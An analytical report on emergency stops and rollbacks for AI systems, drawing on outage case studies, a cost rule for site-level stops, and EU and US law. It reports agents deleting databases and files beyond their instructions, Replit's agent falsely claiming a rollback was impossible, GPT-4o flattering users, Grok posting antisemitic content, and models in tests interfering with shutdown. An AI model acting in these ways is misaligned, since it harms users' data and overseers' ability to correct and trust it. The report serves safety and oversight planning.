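CrowdStrike sells security software that customers install on their own computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a routine update for Windows machines, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made Windows crash. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but more than eight million machines that had already received it crashed.

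The withdrawal protected every computer that had not yet downloaded the file. It also helped crashed computers that could restart and stay online long enough to download the good version. The rest kept crashing first, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround. Many machines were running again within hours. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines with the software were online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete.

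Staff who noticed their site's first crashes could have protected its remaining computers by blocking CrowdStrike's updates, but in Britain only between 5:09 and 6:27 in the morning. Blocking updates did not help computers that had already crashed. A standing rule to install each update two hours late would have avoided the failure, because the bad file was gone by then. But the rule would also delay CrowdStrike's defences against new attacks by two hours.

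Google had prepared an off switch before its cloud service failed on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments went down, reproduces Google's report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had added a feature to it on 29 May, one region at a time. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the staged release did not expose the fault. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with some blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed Service Control everywhere.

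Engineers began work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had the switch ready about 25 minutes after the failure began and finished applying it in every region at 40 minutes. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, considers this quite fast. Still, after finding the cause, they took half an hour to switch off the faulty part everywhere, even though the switch already existed.

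Smaller regions then began to recover. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before retrying, but Service Control did not. Google had to slow the restarts, and the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives the full length of the incident as 7 hours and 27 minutes. A drill that ended once the system was off would never reveal this kind of problem.

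Ventrata posted its first notice at about the time Google finished applying the switch, and was fully working again four hours after the failure began. A stop at Ventrata would have made no difference, since the service had already stopped. The company needed another way to take payments. Google's customers also had trouble finding out what was happening, because the outage disabled Google's status page for about an hour. Some had put their own monitoring on Google's cloud and lost their alarms too. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an older outage in which some engineers went to secure rooms that had backup access to Google's systems. A deployer could arrange something similar on a small scale, such as a stop that works over a separate network.

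Google now plans to spread such policy changes gradually. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether this could cause new failures, since different regions would temporarily be using different data.

AI providers have similar outages. On 11 November 2026, OpenAI's customers could not start new runs of its Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026). A stop at the customer's site did not help here either. A company that relied on those agents overnight needed people, or another system, to do the work.

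### Chatbots withdrawn by their makers

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting.

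The episode lasted about five days. Halving the rollback time would have saved 12 hours, whereas noticing the fault on Friday instead of Sunday would have saved two days. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because a small trial suggested that users liked it. A bigger trial of the same kind would probably have had the same result, since people tend to like flattery.

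For the same reason, an on-site shutdown would have made little difference to most organisations using ChatGPT. Any of them could have told staff to stop using it, but staff who enjoyed the answers were unlikely to report a fault. Only OpenAI could restore the old version or see complaints from everywhere at once.

Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, failed far more obviously. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 added a set of discarded instructions to the bot, including one that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to the US Senate's *Task Force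 Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. It disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., according to a copy of its statement in *Groks instructies*. Even if nobody had noticed anything until just before noon, the bot ran for more than three hours after that. An earlier stop would clearly have shortened the harm, and it was available, because xAI ran the bot and could switch it off. Under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit for investigating suspicious agents, xAI would have disabled Grok by 12:30 p.m. at the latest.

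Grok's fault came from the added instructions, so going back to an earlier model would not have fixed it. xAI's other services using its models were unaffected. The company deleted the instructions and retested the bot with copies of the posts that had triggered the fault. xAI did not say when the bot came back, but Grok was posting on X again by the time Engadget reported the apology that weekend.

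### Agents that delete data

Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database despite his order to freeze all changes. He wrote on SaaStr that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

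The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. By 19 July he had tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts as reported in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback would reverse changes to the database.

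By the time Lemkin saw what had happened, stopping the agent could not bring the data back. Blocking its access beforehand would have prevented the loss. Lemkin had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters, but they did not remove the agent's permission to change the database. Replit later announced that it would separate live databases from development databases. Lemkin could have lost far more time if he had believed the agent and rebuilt the records by hand. Staff need to learn from the documentation, and preferably from a drill, what they can restore, because the system that has just failed may give them a wrong answer.

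In 2026, agents deleted data in several more organisations. The coding agent Cursor reportedly erased a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*), which is too fast for anyone to notice and press a button.

A case from September left slightly more time to react. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten such jobs went well. In the eleventh, the agent cleared out a test folder containing 614 pointers to the originals, followed the pointers, and deleted 48,218 working files in less than two minutes. At a steady pace, roughly 12,000 files would have been lost even if the developer had stopped it after 30 seconds. The agent also deleted the stored history in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Git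 could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. A deployer therefore has to keep its known-good version somewhere the agent cannot write to, for the same reason that it keeps the stop outside the agent's permissions.

A Swedish television company seems to have had no such copy. An AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a coming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at hundreds of days of work and says the premiere was postponed. In November, a law professor asked an agent to renumber some pages, and it deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture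 notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Nobody at the site appears to have stopped the agent partway through in any of these cases. Limits on what the agent could delete, and a copy it couldn't reach, would have helped much more than a faster stop. A stop is more useful when an agent keeps acting for hours. In September 2026, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop one of its own agents, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

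### Where the time went

The table uses local time at the company for Knight, Google and xAI, and UTC for CrowdStrike.

| Case | Fault began | Noticed | Stop or rollback ordered | Stop or rollback effective | Service or data restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | At the open, though emails began at 8:01 | Not published | About 10:15 a.m. | Not published |
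| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 04:09 | Not published | Not published | 05:27 | About 99% of machines by 29 July |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | About 10:45 a.m. | Within 2 minutes | Within 10 minutes | After 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in us-central1, longer for some products |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 24 April | By 27 April | 28 April | About 24 hours later | At the same time |
| Grok, July 2025 | About 11 p.m. on 7 July | Morning of 8 July | Not published | About 3:13 p.m. on 8 July | Within days |
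| Replit, July 2025 | By 18 July | By 18 July | Freeze ordered before the deletion | The freeze failed | By 19 July |

With the two chatbots, most of the delay came before anyone ordered a stop, while at CrowdStrike and Google most of it came during recovery. Google applied its off switch in 40 minutes, but customers waited hours for some products to work again. A deployer that measures only how fast it can switch a system off could easily miss the longest part of the failure.

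Central recovery works well when the same fault appears everywhere. With one decision, CrowdStrike protected every machine that had not yet downloaded the file, and none of those customers had to find the cause. But the supplier can repair only what it can reach over the network. It may also restart too much at once, as Google did, and it chooses the order in which customers recover. In April 2025, free ChatGPT users got the old version back before paid users, so any hospital that depended on a paid account had to wait.

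Sites can all make repairs at the same time, and each can choose what to fix first, such as the computers in its emergency department. A site's speed depends on how many people it has to do the work. Suppose a hospital had 2,000 crashed computers, ten technicians and a repair that took 15 minutes per machine. Each technician would need to work 50 hours, which is more than a week of ordinary shifts. Central recovery would do little for a machine until it could stay online.

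Google's outage also comes closest, among these cases, to showing the harm a shutdown can do, because customers lost the service. Ventrata could not process some payments for several hours. At Knight and xAI, by contrast, switching the system off would have done little damage compared with leaving it on, since neither company was dosing patients or treating drinking water.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

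These failures became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. A regulator charged Knight, millions of computers crashed at CrowdStrike's customers, Grok's remarks were public posts, and Lemkin described his troubles online as they happened. A hospital that notices a wrong dose and stops its prescription assistant within five minutes has no reason to publicize the incident.

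Successful stops of AI systems are surely harder to find than failed ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 sites stop an AI system in a year, 990 of them without trouble, and reporters hear of five of the ten failures. A news search would find five failed stops and no successful ones. Databases of AI incidents that depend on the press have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit includes The Register's article, which was based on Lemkin's posts and appeared before Replit had answered the newspaper's questions. The developer who lost 48,000 files described the loss in a Reddit post that is no longer available.

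Surveys suggest that most incidents stay private. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reports that more than half of British firms said an agent's misbehaviour had affected their business or customers. The survey seems to come from Dataiku, which sells AI software and may benefit from such worries. It also counts firms rather than failures per task, so a firm whose agent made one small error in a million tasks would count the same as one whose agent failed daily. Doctors can estimate how often MH occurs because they have some idea how many anaesthetics hospitals give, but nobody has a comparable count of the tasks AI agents carry out or of the times people stop them.

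The published times are biased because companies mostly write these timelines themselves and decide when a fault counts as noticed. OpenAI's timeline began with Sunday's evidence, although testers had raised doubts before release. Knight's staff had the first warning emails an hour and a half before the market opened. Most of these companies also employ engineers who can repair their own software. A small clinic that needs an outside technician at night would probably take much longer than Google's 40 minutes.

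## Deciding where an AI site needs its own stop

Nobody knows how often AI systems fail badly, so a site cannot decide whether it needs its own stop by looking up a failure rate. It could borrow the reasoning that put dantrolene in operating theatres, if that reasoning fits. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Once the dangerous event begins, harm grows quickly.
2. A known remedy works against it.
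3. The remedy works well only if it is close at hand.
4. Using it by mistake costs little.
5. Keeping it ready is cheap.

The conclusion is that every site that uses the hazard should keep the remedy there.

Even for dantrolene, this conclusion doesn't quite follow, because none of the premises is about how often the event happens. All five are more or less true of a large maternity unit, but such a unit would see MH about once in 1,700 years, so a full cart of its own is probably not worth the price. A sound version of the argument for AI therefore also needs a premise about frequency.

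Nobody seems to have published this comparison between dantrolene and stopping AI systems. O'Brien and colleagues compare an AI shutdown with emergency stops in nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also uses reactors and exchanges. A speaker in Relias Media's *Precautions in Surgery Centers Can Save Patients With Malignant Hyperthermia* likens a $3,000 stock of dantrolene to a defibrillator, which centres buy despite the expense. In the engineering examples, each reactor and lift has its own stop, while an exchange halts trading for everybody at once. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours a central stop, in which a developer would send customers' requests to an older model during an emergency, using measures it had tested in advance.

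### How fast the harm grows

MH speeds up as it goes, because heat from the muscle releases more calcium, whereas an AI fault more often adds errors at a steady pace. In the invented case of the faulty update, the hospital's prescription assistant got eight doses a day wrong, so an hour's delay in stopping it would add a third of a wrong dose on average.

The best-documented real prescription service is slower still. Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic test an AI service that can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or about two a day. At that rate, even if every renewal were wrong, the service would take about nine days to issue 20 of them.

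Minutes hardly matter when an AI system's fault is slow, but the system's pace, unlike an operating list's, can change suddenly. A program that normally sends a few orders an hour can send two a minute if a fault makes it repeat them, and agents have deleted thousands of files in under two minutes. Growing demand can also raise the pace. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company's wider health service already reaches tens of thousands of people a day. If 10,000 of them asked for renewals each day, the AI would handle about seven a minute.

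At the water plant, how quickly a fault causes harm depends on the pumps and the tank. An overdose of chlorine harms nobody while the treated water is still in the tank, but once the water leaves, it may reach a whole town within hours. So the premise about speed is true of some faults at some sites, and each site has to work out how quickly its own faults could cause harm.

### Closing the vaporiser

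Stopping an AI system, like turning off the anaesthetic gas, only removes the cause. That is sometimes enough. In the Japanese series by Toyota and colleagues, nine of the 13 patients who did not receive dantrolene survived.

A stop for an AI system is more like the off switch on an anaesthetic vaporiser than like dantrolene. That strengthens the case for having one on site, though people should expect less from it than from an antidote. Hospitals argue about where to keep dantrolene because it is expensive and expires, but nobody would buy an anaesthetic machine that only a technician in another town could turn off.

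The repair work corresponds to dantrolene, but some actions cannot be repaired. Doctronic's renewals go directly to the patient's pharmacy, so switching off the AI would not recall them. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of the company's doctors, which gives them a chance to catch an error before the patient collects the medicine. The hospital could make more of its assistant's orders reversible by holding the non-urgent ones for an hour before the pharmacy fills them. The water plant can close off a tank of overdosed water, but it cannot recover water already in the pipes.

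A rollback is a less certain remedy than changing the anaesthetic. Doctors know that propofol does not trigger MH, but an older version of an AI system may have the same fault as the new one. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a developer will sometimes have to withdraw earlier versions too, when it is unclear whether a rollback would solve the problem. tianpan.co's *AI feature kill switch not a deploy* (2026), an engineering blog post, adds that the services around a model change on their own schedules, so restoring an earlier version of the model can leave the fault in place.

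Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in different units. A reading of 300 micromoles per litre, which suggests badly damaged kidneys, becomes 3.4 milligrams per decilitre. If the assistant still treats the number as micromoles per litre, it will take 3.4 as a sign of healthy kidneys and order a full dose. Last month's version and the one before it would do the same, so rolling back would not help. The hospital would have to stop the assistant and have doctors order the doses until somebody found the cause.

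In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to put the stop where the system cannot change it.

### One patient at a time, or a thousand sites at once

An MH reaction in one hospital doesn't make a reaction in another more likely, so a central team could learn nothing from the first case that would help it prevent the second. But a faulty update to a hosted model can reach thousands of sites on the same morning. This is the most serious objection to copying the dantrolene rule, because it suggests that the provider, rather than each site, should control the shutdown or rollback.

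A central stop could prevent many wrong doses if hospitals pool their reports. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same assistant, an update makes it get eight doses a day wrong at each one, and staff notice one wrong dose in 20. A hospital on its own would send about 20 wrong doses before staff noticed one, or 20,000 across all the hospitals. Together, the hospitals send 333 wrong doses an hour, so staff would notice a tenth error after about 200 wrong doses, or 36 minutes. If the provider acted on the tenth report and needed two hours to withdraw the update, the total would be about 870 wrong doses instead of 20,000.

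A central stop is also technically simple for such models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems relatively straightforward if they run only in data centres. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *AI models are escaping their cages* would require the largest US developers to be able to shut down AI systems.

The calculation assumes that all ten hospitals report what they saw and that somebody at the provider connects the reports. But a pharmacist who sees one odd dose may well blame a typing error and correct it. The provider may also be slow to act because its stop would cut off every customer, including those for whom the model is working well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who would keep access when the developer restricts everybody else. Those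 customers would then be using a model that the developer has begun to doubt, so they especially need their own stop.

Many faults also begin at the site. If the hospital's laboratory changes its units, the provider will hear only one of its 1,000 customers complain and will reasonably suspect that the fault is the hospital's. The hospital would have to stop the assistant itself, whatever the provider could do, and the water plant has no provider to call.

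Public authorities can also stop a system, but more slowly. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused the next day, on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The state can cancel the trial if it proves unsafe, but even a reply within a day, which is quick for a government, would come too late for a fault that does its harm in an hour.

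Hospitals already keep a first dose of dantrolene at the bedside and a reserve elsewhere, and AI sites could layer their stops in a similar way. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers in individual facilities, in whole countries and across borders. The framework concerns catastrophes much larger than a run of wrong doses, but layers also make sense for a hospital. The hospital would use its own stop for local faults and while waiting for the provider to act, and the provider would use its stop for faults that appear at every site.

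### What a mistaken stop costs

Anaesthetists can give dantrolene on suspicion because it rarely does serious harm, though the risk is greater for a patient already overloaded with fluid, as Gary Ash was. Stopping the prescription assistant on a false alarm gives doctors more work. If a stop adds 20 hours of prescribing a day, half a day adds ten hours, which would cost $1,000 at $100 an hour.

That does little harm as long as the hospital still has enough doctors to do the work. If it has cut staff because the assistant saves work, patients will wait for their medicines, and a mistaken stop could do more harm than a few slightly wrong doses.

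Stopping a prescription renewal service for an afternoon would cause very few deaths, if any, although missing a medicine can kill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The office uses the figure to argue for easier renewals, and it is also the best objection to stopping a renewal service without good reason. But the estimate covers the whole country for a year and includes people who had the tablets at home.

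Utah also already has a fallback for this case. When a prescription has run out, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of most regular medicines without asking the doctor, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. The law excludes controlled drugs, which Doctronic doesn't renew anyway. A patient whose renewal fails on a Friday night can go to the pharmacy that holds the old prescription. The law doesn't cover new prescriptions, which are most of what the hospital's assistant writes.

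At the water plant, a mistaken stop could be worse than the fault it was meant to prevent. If the operators disconnect a model that was dosing correctly and the pumps halt, the town gets water without chlorine. The operators may also struggle to take over by hand. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an AI adviser at an industrial plant can gradually come to run it, so that operators get less practice at manual control. The post presents this as a credible prospect, by analogy with other automated industries, and has no measurements of lost skill. It also notes that such plants still treat independent safety shutdowns as their last line of protection.

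This objection doesn't hold if the plant's simple fixed-rate controller takes over at once, because a false alarm then wastes only a little chlorine and some of the operators' time. A site can therefore limit the harm from false alarms by paying for a good fallback, whereas an anaesthetist can't change dantrolene's side effects.

Dependence also makes people slower to stop a system that really is failing. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early models: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anyone relied on either. They worry that companies will hesitate much longer once customers have built their own services on a model. A hospital manager facing 20 extra hours of prescriptions may hesitate for the same reason.

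### A rule for deciding

The cost of readiness depends on how much of it a site wants. Blocking the assistant's account in the pharmacy system costs very little, but drills, tested old versions and a fallback that works at night cost a good deal more. A critic could point out that thousands of sites would be paying for equipment that most of them never use, which is also true of dantrolene. In both cases, it is sensible to compare the cost with what the site can expect to save.

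A site should keep its own stop if

λ(L_remote − L_local) > C + φF

where

- λ is the number of serious events the site expects in a year;
- L_remote is the loss from one event if the site has to wait for somebody elsewhere to stop the system;
- L_local is the loss from the same event if the site can stop the system itself;
- C is the yearly cost of keeping the local stop ready;
- φ is the number of false alarms a year;
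- F is the cost of each false alarm.

The left side is the loss the site can expect to avoid in a year, and the right side is what it pays. The losses should include harm to patients and residents, even if the site would never have to pay for it.

Dantrolene provides a check on the rule. A hospital that gives 10,000 general anaesthetics a year can expect 0.1 reactions a year. Having the drug on site instead of fetching it lowers the death rate among patients who react by very roughly ten percentage points, which is worth $600,000 per reaction if a life is valued at $6 million. The hospital therefore avoids an expected loss of $60,000 a year, far more than the $850 or so that the cheapest stock costs. A maternity unit that gives 100 a year avoids an expected loss of only $600, less than the stock costs. Both results agree with the cost studies.

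For AI systems the numbers have to be invented, but they show what matters.

| Quantity | Water plant | Prescription assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly upkeep (C) | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| False alarms a year (φ) | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of each false alarm (F) | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss avoided in each event (L_remote − L_local) | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Break-even rate of events | 0.025 a year, or one in 40 years | 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months |

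At the water plant, a switch on site would let operators keep most of the overdosed water in the tank, instead of waiting three hours for a technician while it reached the town. This would save the plant $2 million in illness, flushing and bottled water per serious failure. Upkeep (the simple controller, its maintenance and regular practice) and false alarms together cost $50,000 a year. Dividing that by $2 million gives a break-even rate of one serious failure in 40 years, so the switch is worth having if the plant expects failures more often than that.

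The hospital's case is much less clear. Suppose the provider would take three hours to withdraw the faulty model. At eight wrong doses a day, the hospital's own stop would prevent one wrong dose in that time. If a wrong dose costs $10,000 on average, because most do no harm and a few lead to long hospital stays, the hospital would have to use the stop once every 20 months to justify spending $6,000 a year on it. A hospital could reasonably doubt that it would need the stop that often.

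But a stop is most valuable against a fast fault, so a hospital that judged it by ordinary faults alone would badly undervalue it. If the assistant began sending two wrong orders a minute, a three-hour delay would mean 360 wrong orders, or $3.6 million at the same cost per dose. The same stop would then break even if such a fault happened only once in 600 years. Even if only one serious event in 20 were of this kind, the stop would avoid an average loss of about $190,000 per serious event and break even at one event in about 32 years.

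The rule is useful even though nobody knows λ, because a site needs to know only whether λ is above or below the break-even rate. One site's own record is too short to show this, even if it is good. After five years without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 40 years, a plant would need 120 years without a failure. A hundred similar plants could provide the same evidence in about 14 months if they shared their records honestly. Until they do, the water plant should keep its switch, since few engineers would assume that a new kind of control system fails less than once in 40 years.

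A site can also apply the rule separately to each part of its preparations. The hospital might find that a block on the assistant's account is easily worth having but that maintaining a second model from another provider is not. Failures shared by many customers also affect the result. If a faulty update hits every customer at once, the provider's support line will be busy and L_remote rises. If the provider would notice and withdraw the update before the hospital noticed a problem, L_remote falls to L_local or below, and the local stop adds nothing in that kind of event.

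### Working out a time limit

Operators of an AI site can set their own time limit for a shutdown or rollback by dividing the number of wrong actions they will tolerate by the number the system could take each minute. They have no reason to copy the ten minutes that MHAUS allows for dantrolene.

Suppose a fault makes the prescription assistant send two wrong orders a minute, and the hospital is prepared to accept 20 wrong orders before the assistant stops. The staff then have ten minutes from the start of the fault to stop it. This happens to equal the dantrolene limit, but at four wrong orders a minute the limit would be five minutes. The ten minutes include the time it takes to notice the fault, so if detection takes six, the staff have four left to decide on the stop and carry it out.

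The closest published idea is in tianpan.co's *The kill switch with a latency budget your incident never met* (2026), which compares how long a switch takes with how fast the system does harm. The post likens most AI kill switches to fire extinguishers signed off without anyone timing how long they take to reach. It is one engineer's opinion, without data, but the comparison is fair. In the invented drill earlier, the hospital needed 30 minutes from the first report until the pharmacy system refused the assistant's orders. At two wrong orders a minute, 60 more would go out in that time.

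Besides making the stop faster, the hospital could slow the assistant down. O'Brien and colleagues say developers can limit how often customers use a model. A deployer can also set its own limit. If the pharmacy system accepts only one order every two minutes from the assistant, 20 wrong orders take 40 minutes to arrive, which leaves enough time for six minutes of detection and 30 minutes to complete the stop. The limit would still allow 720 orders a day, well above the usual 400, though doctors might have to wait after the morning round.

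The number of wrong orders a hospital can tolerate depends on the drug. Utah's AI office recommended that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm, and ask patients about bleeding before each renewal of blood thinners such as apixaban. A hospital might accept 20 wrong doses of an allergy tablet before it stopped the assistant, but no wrong doses of a blood thinner. If it will accept none, somebody has to check each order before it goes out, because even a fast stop would come after the first error.

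With a slow fault, such as the one in the invented Wednesday case, nearly all the time is spent detecting it, so it would make little difference whether the pharmacist then needed four minutes or 40 to stop the assistant.

In the last stage of the Utah trial, doctors would review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. At the pace of the first nine months, that is three to seven renewals. If one in 50 were wrong, a month's sample would have at most a 13% chance of including an error. If the AI issued two renewals a minute, the sample would contain thousands and would almost certainly include errors, but about 1,700 wrong renewals would have gone out by the end of the month. The sample is not the only safeguard, because Doctronic also promises automatic monitoring of every conversation, and pharmacists may notice errors. A second Utah trial, of an AI that issues new acne prescriptions, ends with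 a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). That would cut the longest wait for a review from a month to a week.

The water plant's time limit depends on its tank. Suppose the model sets the chlorine pump to ten times the normal dose, and the treated water mixes in a tank that holds four hours' supply. The chlorine concentration in the tank climbs towards ten times normal, reaching 10 − 9e^(−t/4) times normal after t hours. If it must not exceed four times normal, the operators have about 97 minutes. If they test the water by hand once an hour, they may take 60 of those minutes to detect the problem, leaving 37, and a technician three hours away would arrive too late.

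A sensor in the tank that raised the alarm within five minutes would leave the operators an hour and a half. But if the model adds too much chlorine because that same sensor reads too low, the alarm will not go off. The plant needs a second sensor for the alarm, one the model does not use.

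## Requiring, checking and paying for readiness at AI sites

A water company that works out its 97-minute limit may still decide not to buy the second sensor, because the town would bear much of the harm from a chlorine overdose. Hospitals similarly had little reason to buy dantrolene until ministries and inspectors pressed them. The strictest law on stopping AI systems is European, and its main duties do not apply yet.

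### Europe's stop button, now due in 2027 or 2028

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the deployers of systems it classes as high-risk and on the providers, the companies that put those systems on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place.

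Because Article 14 calls for a halt in a "safe state", a button that only froze the water plant's pumps would not be enough. The supplier would have to include the fixed-rate controller or tell the plant to install one. But Article 14 sets no time limit and requires no drill.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the version the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduced before this year's amendment, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. It must also tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority "without undue delay". A hospital cannot suspend an assistant it has no way to disconnect, so the article implies that the site needs a way to stop the system. But an inspector would have little to check before something went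 wrong.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which had made the burden heavier than expected.

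Water supply is one of the listed fields, while the prescription assistant would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date. But the plant's model is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and the amendment narrows that term. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and software meant only for automation or better performance does not count. A supplier could therefore market the model as dosing automation and argue that it needs no stop button. A regulator might well reply that chlorination exists to protect health. Either way, the duty would depend on the supplier's stated purpose for the model, when it should depend on how the model can affect the water.

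### American laws and the duty that Montana dropped

Under NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework, organisations that deploy AI should have a way to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should make clear who is responsible for doing so. Each organisation decides how quickly it should be able to do this.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, so it would not have applied to the water plant's local model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

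Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and effective 1 January 2027, has no shutdown requirement either and allows 72 hours for such reports. These reports may help a state learn about a dangerous model, but even 24 hours is far too long for a hospital whose assistant is sending two wrong orders a minute.

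Montana came much closer to a rule like the one for dantrolene. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) applied to anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure. It would have required deployers to be able to disable the system and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", after considering what the shutdown itself might disrupt. Deployers would also have needed a plan that included a fallback, which they would have had to review every year and test.

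None of this is in the final law. Montana Legislature records show that the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown duty. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the deployer only to write a reasonable risk management policy, and only after it has started using the system. The policy must consider NIST's framework or a similar one, so its writers should come across the passage on deactivation, but they don't have to act on it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the Act.

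The act also covers fewer systems than the bill did. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it does not define that term. It also exempts systems for narrow procedural tasks, and the water plant's supplier could argue that setting a pump is such a task. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The bill's title there still includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", so someone who read only the title could think the duty was in force.

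### Promises from companies and governments

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 concerns developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies are to monitor models in use and remedy the problems they find, possibly by withdrawing a model. But the article lists no commitment to be able to stop a model, and no commitments for deployers.

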